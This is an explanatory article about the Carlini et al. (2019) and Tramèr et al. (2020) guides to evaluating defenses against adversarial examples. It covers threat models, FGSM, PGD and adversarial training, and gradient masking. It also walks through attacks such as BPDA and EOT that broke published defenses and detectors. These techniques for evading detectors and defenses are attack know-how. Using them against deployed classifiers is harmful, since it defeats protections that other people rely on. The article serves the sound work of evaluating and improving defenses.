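# Aleksander Madry's coauthored guides to evaluating adversarial robustness and adaptive attacks

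## Why defenses against adversarial examples are hard to test

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually very slightly, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. For example, an image classifier may label a photograph of a truck as a frog after someone adds a faint pattern to it, even though a person still sees a truck. A defense is a model, or an addition to a model, meant to resist such inputs. Researchers have published hundreds of defenses, and most of those that outsiders attacked seriously gave far less protection than their authors had reported.

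Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist at MIT, coauthored two guides to testing defenses against adversarial examples. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), offers principles and a checklist. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), breaks thirteen published defenses and explains how the authors found each attack. Both are written for readers who already know how attacks work and how they go wrong.

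### The standard test

An attacker with no limits would always win, for example by replacing the picture of the truck with a picture of a frog. A testable defense therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. In a white-box attack they know everything about the model, including its weights, and in a black-box attack they see only its outputs. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change to an input that the threat model allows, measured by a chosen distance. For images the usual distance is ℓ∞, the largest change to any single number in the input.

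Most of the field's results come from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The standard budget lets the attacker raise or lower each number by at most 8. Researchers write this as 8/255, or about 0.031, because they rescale the values to run from 0 to 1.

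Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, and clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly without an attack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected both figures for 98 models that RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists for this CIFAR-10 test. The most robust of them has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier has 99.5% clean accuracy. Even the most robust model therefore misclassifies about a quarter of the test images when an attacker can make only changes that people can barely see.

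### How tiny changes add up

The simplest possible classifier shows where the attacker's power comes from. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "truck" if the total is positive. An attacker who knows the weights can lower every input that has a positive weight and raise every input that has a negative one. Each change then pushes the total in the same direction. If the average weight has size 0.01, moving each input by 8/255 shifts the total by

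3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

A truck that scored 0.5 now scores below zero, so the classifier mislabels it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the general formula for the worst-case shift, which is ε·m·n for n inputs with an average weight size of m. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε.

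Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because the individual changes mostly cancel out. If every weight in the example has size 0.01 and the attacker picks each direction by coin flip, the typical shift is about 0.017, roughly 1/55 of the worst case. A model can therefore pass many random trials and still fail against an attacker who chooses each direction deliberately.

Neural networks have no single list of weights to read off, so an attacker uses the gradient instead. The attacker first chooses an attack loss, a quantity that rises as the model gets closer to failing. This is usually cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient shows whether a small increase in each input value would raise or lower that loss. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every value by the full ε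 in a single step, in the direction the gradient indicates. On a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, with a larger ε of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale.

They also argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave in a largely linear way, but later evidence has weakened that claim. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found marked non-linearity even close to an input, and more of it in the FGSM direction than in random directions. The combined effect of many small changes doesn't depend on perfect linearity, but if the loss surface bends, a single large step is a poor way to find the worst point within the perturbation budget.

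### PGD and adversarial training

The obvious repair is to take many short steps and recompute the gradient after each. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does this. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. For an ℓ∞ budget, the update is

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(xₜ, y) ) ).

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y is its correct label and L is the attack loss. The gradient, ∇ₓ L, has one number for each of the 3,072 inputs. Taking the sign keeps only the direction of each number, so every input moves by the same step size α. The projection, Proj, then brings any value that is more than ε from its original value back within that limit. In practice it also keeps values within the legal range for a pixel. The attack usually starts from a random point within ε of the original image, and a careful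 tester runs it several times from different starts.

Madry's group restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

The same paper turned the attack into a defense. In adversarial training, the trainer runs PGD against the network as it learns, and trains it to give the correct label on the altered images. Formally, the trainer looks for the network weights θ that solve

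min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximization is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately, and the outer minimization is ordinary training. Training with a weak inner attack does not make a network robust to stronger ones. Networks trained on FGSM examples at large perturbation budgets learned to classify those examples correctly but had no robustness to PGD.

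Adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 and seven PGD steps of size 2, produced a network with 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture trained normally. The robust network kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD, and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

Those last three figures describe the same network under progressively better attacks. A measured robust accuracy is always an upper bound on the true one, since a better attack may find adversarial examples that the first one missed. The public *cifar10 challenge* (2017) that Madry's group ran shows the same effect over a longer period. The group released a network trained in this way, and in December 2017 twenty-step PGD left it with 47.04% accuracy. In August 2018 an outside entrant, Tianhang Zheng, reduced that to 45.21% by adding ten random restarts and to 44.71% with a different attack.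 A drop of two or three points over eight months is a good result for a defense, since many others lost nearly all their measured robust accuracy to the first competent outside attack.

### When the gradient misleads

When a defense seems more robust than it is, the usual cause is gradient masking. A defense masks gradients when it hides or scrambles the information that attacks like PGD follow, without removing the adversarial examples. This can happen by accident. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a published CIFAR-10 model whose raw output scores were so large that it gave its chosen label a probability of almost exactly 1. This makes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant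 made PGD work much better without changing any of the model's decisions.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) sorted the gradient masking they found by its cause. Some defenses contain a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Others make random choices, so the gradient from one run misleads the attacker about the next. Others chain so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

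For steps without a usable gradient, they introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defense unchanged to get its output, but replaces the step with a similar smooth one when computing the gradient. If the step is a filter that cleans up an image and returns something close to the original, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the filter did nothing. The gradients are slightly wrong and the attack needs more iterations, but it usually succeeds.

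Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and the jumps between rows destroy the gradient. Its inventors built an attack for this encoding that left 50% accuracy at the standard budget. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% by using BPDA with a sloped version of the jumps. BPDA is still useful. On RobustBench, a 2024 model for CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, scored 44.78% under the site's standard attacks but 42.25% under BPDA.

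Against random choices, the attacker averages. Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, runs the defense several times on the same image, takes the gradient each time and follows the mean:

gradient ≈ (1/n) · [ ∇f₁(x) + ∇f₂(x) + … + ∇fₙ(x) ],

where each fᵢ is the model with one draw of its randomness. The number of draws can be small. One defense switched off neurons at random, and ten draws per step were enough to bring its accuracy to 0%. Another resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its inventors had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible", and EOT reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

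An attacker can also do without the model's gradients. Score-based attacks query the model with slightly different inputs and estimate the slope from how its confidence changes. Label-based attacks use only the predicted label. The best known is the Boundary Attack, which moves along the border between the right label and a wrong one to find points closer and closer to the original image. Carlini and colleagues note that black-box attacks often need more than 100,000 queries, and that the gradient-free attacks of 2019 did poorly against randomized models. Black-box attacks are still useful for testing because a white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and more, so a black-box attack that does better is strong evidence of gradient masking.

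### A failed attack proves little

Anyone can check a successful attack by confirming that the altered image is within the perturbation budget and that the model gets it wrong. This shows that the defense is weak on that image. When an attack fails, the defense may be strong, or the attacker may have picked a bad loss function, stopped too early or followed a masked gradient, and a table of results looks the same either way. Athalye and colleagues write that a defender must show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker only has to find one that does.

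A mathematical proof of robustness, where one is available, avoids the difficulty of testing. In 2019, such proofs covered only specific test images, mostly on networks designed for the purpose, and the best unproven defenses appeared to withstand far larger changes to an image than the proofs could guarantee. Without a proof, researchers have to argue that a defense works because attacks on it failed, and that evidence is only as strong as the attacks they tried.

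A defense can stop existing attacks and still be unsafe, so testing it against those attacks is not enough. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2018) compared stopping only existing attacks to fixing a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places by making it shift them 14 places instead. The old decoding method no longer works, but the new cipher is no safer. Testers need an adaptive attack, which is designed against a particular defense by someone who knows how it works.

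### Broken in batches

Before 2019, outsiders did most of the testing of defenses after publication, and they tested many defenses at once. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed all ten detection methods they tested, which came from seven papers. Six of the methods performed significantly worse than believed even against an attack that was not designed to evade the detector.

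The detector that Carlini and Wagner found hardest to defeat ran a network many times with random neurons switched off and flagged any input on which the answers varied. Their first adaptive attack combined the classifier and detector into one function, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. A less persistent team might have stopped there and wrongly reported that the defense was robust. Carlini and Wagner worked out that the combined function was badly scaled for their optimizer, wrote a different attack loss, and got past the detector 98% of the time.

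Athalye and colleagues did the same with nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. Four examples show how large the errors were, each at a perturbation budget that the defense's inventors had used.

| Defense | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under the attacks of Athalye and colleagues |
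|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding images from clean patches and similar transformations (ImageNet) | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean images (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 9% |

Adversarial training without the encoding did better than the 30% in the first row. Madry's adversarially trained network was one of the two defenses in the study that did not mask gradients. It kept 47% accuracy at the standard budget, and the attacks did not invalidate the claims in the original paper.

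In the slides for his 2019 keynote, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini marked the defenses from five conferences between 2016 and 2018 as broken or mostly broken. He also marked some from a sixth that way.

### From web page to guides

Carlini's 2018 recommendations grew out of a talk he gave at ICML, another large machine-learning conference, where his paper with Athalye and Wagner had won a best paper award. He posted them as a web page, which is now marked at the top as out of date, with a pointer to the 2019 guide he wrote with eight others. The guide repeats several passages almost word for word, including the warning against relying on FGSM alone.

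The 2019 guide has nine authors, from Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen. They include Carlini and Athalye, who had broken defenses, Ian Goodfellow, who was first author of the FGSM paper, and Madry and Dimitris Tsipras, who cowrote the PGD paper. The guide lists its authors by how much each contributed to the text, and Madry is eighth. The 2020 paper has four authors. It marks Florian Tramèr, Carlini and Wieland Brendel as equal contributors and lists Madry last, without the mark. It doesn't otherwise describe who did what. Neither paper gives grounds for crediting its ideas to Madry in particular.

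Madry's clearest individual link to both guides is the 2017 work on PGD and adversarial training. The 2019 guide recommends PGD as the starting point for attacks under an ℓ∞ budget, and the 2020 paper builds on PGD throughout. Both use adversarial training as a baseline for new defenses, and several of the thirteen defenses in the 2020 paper fall short of it.

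## The 2019 guide: principles and checklist

The 2019 guide gives principles for testing a defense, then a checklist of common mistakes. Carlini and colleagues included a check only if it would have revealed the flaw in several broken evaluations they knew of.

### Reasons to study robustness

The most obvious reason is security. Some people will try to get spam past a filter or an advertisement past an ad-blocker because they have something to gain from it.

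Attacks are also a way to look for rare failures when nobody is attacking. Suppose a system fails one time in a billion. The chance that a million random tests include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001,

or just under 0.1%, so random testing would almost never distinguish this system from one that never fails. An attacker looks for the failure deliberately. If a strong attacker can't find one, the system is unlikely to run into one by bad luck.

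The third reason is to compare machines with people. Even on tasks where a model is more accurate than humans, an attacker can often reduce its accuracy to that of random guessing by making small changes to the input. Carlini and colleagues take this as a sign that people and machines make decisions in fundamentally different ways.

The right test depends on the reason for evaluating robustness. A spam filter whose weights are secret needs a different threat model from a self-driving car's vision system. But all three reasons require estimating the worst case, so the tester always has to assume an attacker who will take as long as necessary to find the best attack.

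### Making the claim precise

A threat model makes a claim of robustness falsifiable. Without one, researchers who propose a defense can always reply that a successful attack doesn't count. The definition of a successful attack depends on the application. In malware detection, for example, the defender may care about malicious programs that pass as harmless but not about harmless programs that set off an alarm.

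Once the threat model fixes a distance D and a budget ε, robustness becomes a number. One common definition is the worst-case loss within the budget:

average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ with D(x, x′) < ε of L(f(x′), y) ].

Here x is an image, y its correct label, x′ the changed image and f the model. If the loss L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this is the share of images that an attacker can make the model get wrong, which is 1 minus the robust accuracy. The other definition is the average size of the smallest successful change:

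average over (x, y) of [ min over x′ that fool the model of D(x, x′) ].

The linear truck classifier described earlier shows the difference. It has 3,072 weights with an average size of 0.01, so moving every input by d in the worst direction lowers the score by 30.72 × d. A truck image that scores 0.5 reaches zero when d is about 0.016, or roughly 4/255. With a budget of 8/255, this image counts as a failure under the first definition and has a distance of about 4/255 under the second.

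Computing either number exactly is usually infeasible for a neural network, so testers estimate it with attacks. A weak attack underestimates the worst-case loss and overestimates the smallest successful change, and both errors make the defense look better than it is.

### What the attacker may know

Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from 19th-century cryptography that says to assume the attacker knows exactly how the system works. A defender may still keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. A defense may therefore use fresh random numbers for each input, as long as the attacker knows their distribution, but it may not rely on adding a fixed random vector to the model's output, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the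 observed one.

Testing a defense against an attacker who doesn't know it exists is therefore of little value. Carlini and Wagner included such attackers in their 2017 study of detectors, but they now discourage others from citing that study to justify such tests.

Attackers have to follow the threat model too. If researchers claim that a defense resists changes of up to 1.5 in ℓ2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), only an attack within that limit refutes the claim. An attack that stays within 0.1 in ℓ∞ distance but exceeds the ℓ2 limit doesn't refute it, though it may show that the defense is of little practical use.

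Once a defense is finished, its inventors have to try as hard as they can to break it. This is difficult to do well, so Carlini and colleagues ask them to help others check the defense by releasing their code and the exact trained model they tested, with a one-line command that runs the whole defense on an input. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked the ICLR 2018 defenses, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as evaluating them. Independent checks were also rare. In 2019, about one paper re-evaluated earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

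### The dispute over small changes

Most defense papers assume an attacker who receives an image and may change it only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued that such papers mostly study "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Pirates who stream a boxing match can visibly crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because their viewers don't mind. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker's changes had to be undetectable, and found no compelling example. They also objected to the usual ways of measuring the distance between images, because shifting most images by one pixel counts as a large change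 even though a person would hardly notice it.

Goodfellow coauthored both this critique and the 2019 guide. Carlini and colleagues cite the critique and agree that the small-change threat model is "highly limited", but they argue that it is precise enough to support careful work and that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too.

That second argument holds whenever a realistic attacker can make the small changes as well as others, since extra options can't make an attacker weaker. It is less convincing for malware, where the attacker edits a program and may not be able to produce every small change in the numbers that the classifier reads. It also doesn't address the point about the stop sign. Resistance to small changes does little to help a defender whose attackers have an easier method, and adversarial training usually reduces accuracy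 on clean inputs somewhat.

The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Gilmer and colleagues criticized only work that claims a security benefit, so their criticism does not apply to the guide's other two reasons for studying robustness. Carlini and colleagues also included much of that criticism in their checklist. Authors who claim a security benefit must model a realistic attacker, and anyone who limits the size of changes must justify the limit.

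Later researchers have kept the small-change threat model while recognizing its limits. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) treats it as a natural starting point, but criticizes threat models that apply the same limit in every direction and to every image. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) shows one way to choose a perturbation budget for a particular use. Six US election security experts examined physical adversarial examples and voted on which noise levels were imperceptible. For ℓ∞ they chose 16/255, twice the standard CIFAR-10 budget.

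Carlini and Tramèr returned to the question in *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on language models. They and their coauthors call resistance to small changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and say that the problem remains largely unsolved. They also point out that the field lost a natural limit like ε under which to compare defenses when it moved on to language models, because any prompt that draws out a harmful answer counts as a successful attack.

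### The checklist

The February 2019 version has 25 main items in three tiers.

| Tier | Items | Examples of what to do |
|---|---|---|
| Severe flaws, which can invalidate the whole result | 9 | State a precise threat model, use adaptive attacks, report clean accuracy, list all attack settings |
| Common pitfalls, which apply to many defenses | 9 | Try attacks that don't use gradients, average over randomness, check that attacks have run long enough |
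| Special cases, which apply to fewer defenses | 7 | Try random noise, remove parts of the defense, test new attacks on models known to be weak |

Some checklist items concern the choice of attacks. An adversarially trained model may have adapted to the attack it trained on, so testers should also use substantially different ones. Running both PGD and the Basic Iterative Method adds little because they are nearly identical apart from PGD's random start. Testers should also run both untargeted attacks, which try to cause any wrong answer, and targeted attacks on each possible wrong answer. Targeted attacks are harder in theory, but they optimize a different quantity and sometimes work better.

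Other items are about fair comparison. If a defense claimed 99% accuracy and a later attack reduced it to 80%, new papers should compare their results with the 80% figure. A paper on a defense that rejects suspicious inputs should also report how many normal inputs it rejects, since a detector can catch every attack by rejecting everything.

### Tests that expose a faulty attack

The most useful checks compare two attacks, one of which should logically do better. If the other does better, the tester knows that something is wrong, even without knowing the model's true robustness. Five of these checks come from a list of warning signs by Athalye and colleagues, and many defense papers now report them. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) gives figures for one adversarially trained model, which show what normal results look like.

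An attack with many steps should beat a single-step attack because it can adjust its direction after each step. If the single step does better, the longer attack has probably got stuck. In the 2024 paper, the model's accuracy was 76.31% after one step of PGD and 43.65% after twenty. When a model fails this check, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss after each step and trying a smaller step size.

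A larger budget should never make an attack less effective, because it allows every change that a smaller one does. The model's accuracy fell from 43.65% at a budget of 8/255 to 10.70% at 16/255, 0.49% at 32/255 and 0% at 64/255.

At a budget of 0.5, accuracy must fall to chance. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so every pixel is within 0.5 of the middle, and the attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey. The model then can't tell the images apart, so with ten equally common classes it is right about one time in ten. Any evaluation that reports much higher accuracy at this budget has used a faulty attack. This happened with a defense based on error-correcting codes, which the 2020 paper later broke. With no limit on the budget, accuracy should reach 0%.

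White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks. In a transfer attack, which is one kind of black-box attack, the tester makes adversarial examples against a similar model and tries them on the defended one. Transfer attacks are good at exposing masked gradients because they don't use the defended model's gradients. In the 2024 paper, the white-box attack was stronger, as expected: it left 43.65% accuracy, compared with 59.17% for a transfer attack. If the black-box attack does better, the tester should look at the images on which only it succeeds and find out why the white-box attack fails on them.

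Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed, but checking this takes many guesses. Athalye and colleagues suggested at least 100,000 per image, and the 2019 guide recommends a few hundred thousand on about a hundred images. The 2024 paper used only 100 per image, so its clean result is weak evidence that its gradient attack worked.

Doubling the number of attack steps should not lower the model's accuracy. If it does, the attack had not finished. In 2018 Carlini had recommended at least 1,000 steps. The guide keeps roughly that scale for CIFAR-10 at the standard perturbation budget, where white-box attacks generally finish in under 100 or 1,000 steps, but it mentions a case that took a million. Passing this test doesn't prove that the attack works, since extra steps don't help an attack that has no usable gradient.

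If a defense makes random choices, the attack should succeed once the tester holds those choices constant. If it still fails, something other than the randomness is stopping it, probably a fault in the attack. After repairing the attack, the tester can gradually restore the randomness and check that the success rate begins to fall.

Ordinary software errors can also spoil an attack. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found that the versions of PGD in the four most-used Python attack libraries returned the last image they tried. If an earlier image had fooled the model but the last one did not, the software discarded the adversarial example and recorded a failure.

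### Counting the worst case for each image

A common way of combining the results of several attacks overstates robustness. Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly before any attack. Attack A fools it on images 1 to 4, and attack B on images 5 to 8.

| Images | Under attack A | Under attack B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 5–8 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 9–10 | right | right | right |
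| **Accuracy** | **60%** | **60%** | **20%** |

A paper that reports the accuracy under its best single attack would say 60%. But a real attacker can try both attacks on every image and keep whichever works, which leaves only images 9 and 10. With f equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the correct figure is

mean over images x of [ min over attacks a of f(a(x)) ],

and not

min over attacks a of [ mean over images x of f(a(x)) ].

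Carlini and colleagues say the two numbers are often very close in practice, but they still recommend counting per image. Counting this way also prevents authors from claiming that one defense is better against attack A and another against attack B, which is uninformative when one of the attacks is weak.

### What a passed checklist proves

Carlini and colleagues say that the checklist items are neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation, and the first item warns against following the list mindlessly. They expect that some completely ineffective defenses would pass every check, and note that some of the strongest, such as the adversarial training of Madry's group, don't. They don't say which checks it misses, but these probably aren't the ones for masked gradients, since Athalye and colleagues list five such checks and found that the group had run them all.

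Later work confirmed that a defense can pass the best-known checks and still be weak. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported that many-step attacks beat single-step ones, white-box attacks beat black-box ones, and accuracy fell to 0% when changes to the input were unlimited. The original PGD attack left this defense with 32.32% accuracy. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) showed that a different attack reduces it to 0.71%.

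Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied a defense that adds random noise inside the network and passes all five checks from the 2018 list. On 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 4/255, adding the noise to an adversarially trained network seemed to raise its accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the network without noise. It was a mistake to treat the five warning signs as a complete test. Following the 2019 guide would have exposed the problem, because it has a separate item on averaging over randomness.

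An attack can also perform poorly when the gradients are intact. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) examined four defenses whose robustness had been overestimated, though they showed no clear sign of masked gradients. One part of the attack loss dominated the rest and steered the attack in a poor direction.

### A living document

Carlini and colleagues called the guide a living document and promised to update the checklist periodically, because they expected the common mistakes to change. The changelog in its public repository lists only the first version and, two days later, an explanation of the author order. The text there has also had a few small changes that the changelog omits. It now recommends starting attacks from several random points and plotting the loss as well as the success rate, since the loss may still be improving after the success rate has levelled off. These additions refine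 the 2019 advice but don't cover new kinds of mistakes.

### Planting an adversarial example

One of the guide's special-case items is to try a new attack on a model that the tester has deliberately broken. Zimmermann and colleagues, who include three of the 2020 paper's four authors, developed this idea into a general test of attacks.

The tester keeps every layer of the defended network except the last. For each test image, they make many slightly changed copies well inside the perturbation budget and at least one copy exactly at its edge. They then train a new last layer to give the original and the inner copies one label and the edge copies another. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, each edge copy is an adversarial example, because it is within the budget and gets a different label from the original. The tester then runs the attack from the defense's original evaluation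 on the modified network. If the attack can't find an adversarial example that certainly exists, there is no reason to trust its failure on the real defense. To pass, the attack has to succeed on at least 95% of the images and should do much better than random guessing with a similar number of tries.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses, some of which also appear in the 2020 paper. Eleven of the original evaluations failed, including those of two defenses that nobody had yet broken. One was a 2021 defense by Sarkar and colleagues, whose attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time because a bug let some of the network's internal settings change during the attack. After fixing the bug and increasing the number of steps from 20 to 75, Zimmermann and colleagues found every planted example, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at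 most 1%. The other was a detector whose inventors had attacked only the classifier behind it. An attack on both the detector and the classifier reduced the defense's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to move the model away from whatever label it had predicted, even if that label was wrong, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't catch this error because the rebuilt classifier always labels the original image correctly. In the other, the planted examples were too easy to find, and random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. The test also works most directly on networks with a linear last layer, so inventors of more unusual defenses have to design their own version.

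## The 2020 guide: how thirteen defenses were broken

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost no one who proposed a defense in 2017 tested it with an adaptive attack, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. To test whether the defenses had also become more robust, they attacked thirteen recent ones and found that all were weaker than their inventors had reported.

Earlier papers of this kind had mostly shown only the attack that finally worked. Many readers copied that attack but didn't learn from it how to find a different one for a different defense. Tramèr and colleagues therefore also describe their guesses and failed attempts, in the order they made them.

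### Choosing and attacking the defenses

Each defense had to have been accepted at one of three large machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, after peer review, and had to illustrate a distinct idea. If two defenses seemed likely to fail for the same reason, the team kept only one. They chose the defenses before they knew the results and reported on all of them, so they didn't get thirteen successes by leaving out failed attacks. But they chose for variety, not at random, so the result doesn't show what share of all published defenses would fail.

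For each defense, they first read the paper, looking for reasons why the original evaluation might have missed something. They then read the code, which the inventors of all thirteen defenses had published or supplied on request. They formed hypotheses, built a simple attack loss, and chose a method to optimize it, revising the loss and the method when the attack failed. They used the same threat model as the inventors.

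Reading the code often helped. In the original evaluation of a defense called Turning a Weakness into a Strength, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with one attack loss and over 32% with another, although these two losses usually perform within a few percentage points of each other. The gap arose because the inventors' PGD code didn't take the sign of the gradient, so the attack barely moved when the model was confident and the gradient was tiny. *Indicators of Attack Failure* later re-tested one part of this defense on 100 images. Normalizing the gradient and doubling the number of steps to 100 reduced accuracy from 77% to 1%.

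### Recurring themes

The guide's main rule is to keep attacks simple. The attacker starts with ordinary gradient steps on a suitable loss and adds complexity only when that fails, because it is much easier to work out why a simple attack failed. *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* tested its defense with an attack that added four loss terms together, and an optimizer was unlikely to satisfy all four at once. The paper's detector accepts an image only if the model's answer survives random noise and a gradient attack could change that answer within a few steps. Tramèr and colleagues made an adversarial example with very high confidence, which survives noise, and then searched along the straight line between it and the original image for a point that also passed the second check. Their attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the adversarial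 examples.

Six more specific themes recur across the thirteen cases. One is to attack the whole defense. The Robust Sparse Fourier Transform compresses and rebuilds each image before classifying it. Its inventors made adversarial examples for the classifier alone and then passed them through the compression. They claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits after an attacker changed 55 pixels, even though earlier work had found that changing 25 pixels can change how a person labels a digit. The 2020 guide's attack included the compression in its gradient calculation and needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended model.

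It also helps to find the part of a complicated defense that matters. One defense based on generative models used three networks and combined four terms into a score for each class. Only one term varied much between classes, and attacking it alone reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 5%.

An attacker can often choose an easier objective, such as aiming at one wrong class at a time. Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy assigns each class a fixed point and picks the class whose point is nearest to the network's output. The new attack moved the output towards each wrong class's point in turn, which reduced accuracy to under 0.5%.

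The attack loss should also be consistent, meaning that raising it always makes the attack stronger. An attacker can maximize an inconsistent loss and still not fool the defense. Once the loss is sound, the attacker should try different methods and settings for optimizing it.

The last theme concerns defenses that their inventors combine with adversarial training: the attack used in training must itself be adapted to the defense.

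These themes are not strict rules, as the attack on EMPIR shows. EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers with different precision. The team attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities, knowing that this loss was inconsistent because two votes are enough to win. The attack still reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5%. Zimmermann and colleagues later identified EMPIR's original evaluation as the one in which the attack sometimes corrected the model's mistakes.

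### The thirteen results

The percentages in the table are robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the standard budget of 8/255 unless otherwise noted. The rows use different measures and budgets, so they can't be used to rank the defenses.

| Defense | How it works | Original result | Result under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Keeps only the largest outputs in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
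| The Odds are Odd | Flags images whose scores react strongly to noise | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |
| Generative Classifiers | Scores each class by rebuilding the image and label | No figure in the guide | Attack always succeeds |
| Robust Sparse Fourier Transform | Compresses and rebuilds the image | Over 75% with 55 pixels changed (digits) | Median of 14.8 changed pixels is enough |
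| Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy | Trains with a different loss | 31.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Error Correcting Codes | Combines networks that answer different yes-or-no questions | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble Diversity | Trains several networks to disagree about wrong classes | 48% (budget 0.01) | 0% (budget 0.01) |
| EMPIR | Takes a vote among networks of different precision | 13.5% (budget 0.1) | 1.5% (budget 0.031) |
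| Temporal Dependency | Compares transcripts of part and all of a speech recording | No figure in the guide | Always evaded, with a median change of 46, against 41 without the defense |
| Mixup Inference | Blends the image with other images | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image | 35%, or 50% with adversarial training | 15%, or 32% with adversarial training |
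| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | Trains one detector for each class | 30% and 55% (two versions) | 11% and 37% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Checks resistance to noise and distance from a wrong answer | No figure in the guide | 0%, with nothing detected (original budget) |

Croce and Hein list 31.4% as the claimed figure for that defense. The original ME-Net figures come from a rerun of its inventors' attack. The changes for Temporal Dependency are measured on a scale of 65,536 sound levels.

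### Ensemble Diversity: an attack that stopped too early

Ensemble Diversity averages the predictions of several networks. The training objective rewards differences in how the networks spread probability over the wrong classes, which should make it harder for one small change to the input to fool them all. The design does not hide gradients, so Tramèr and colleagues expected ordinary attacks to work.

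The original evaluation included many attacks, but three of them were close relatives of PGD. Two results were also odd. At a budget of 0.02, the defense scored 30.4%, higher than the 27.8% of a leading adversarially trained model. PGD was a weaker attack than the Basic Iterative Method, although PGD's random start usually helps.

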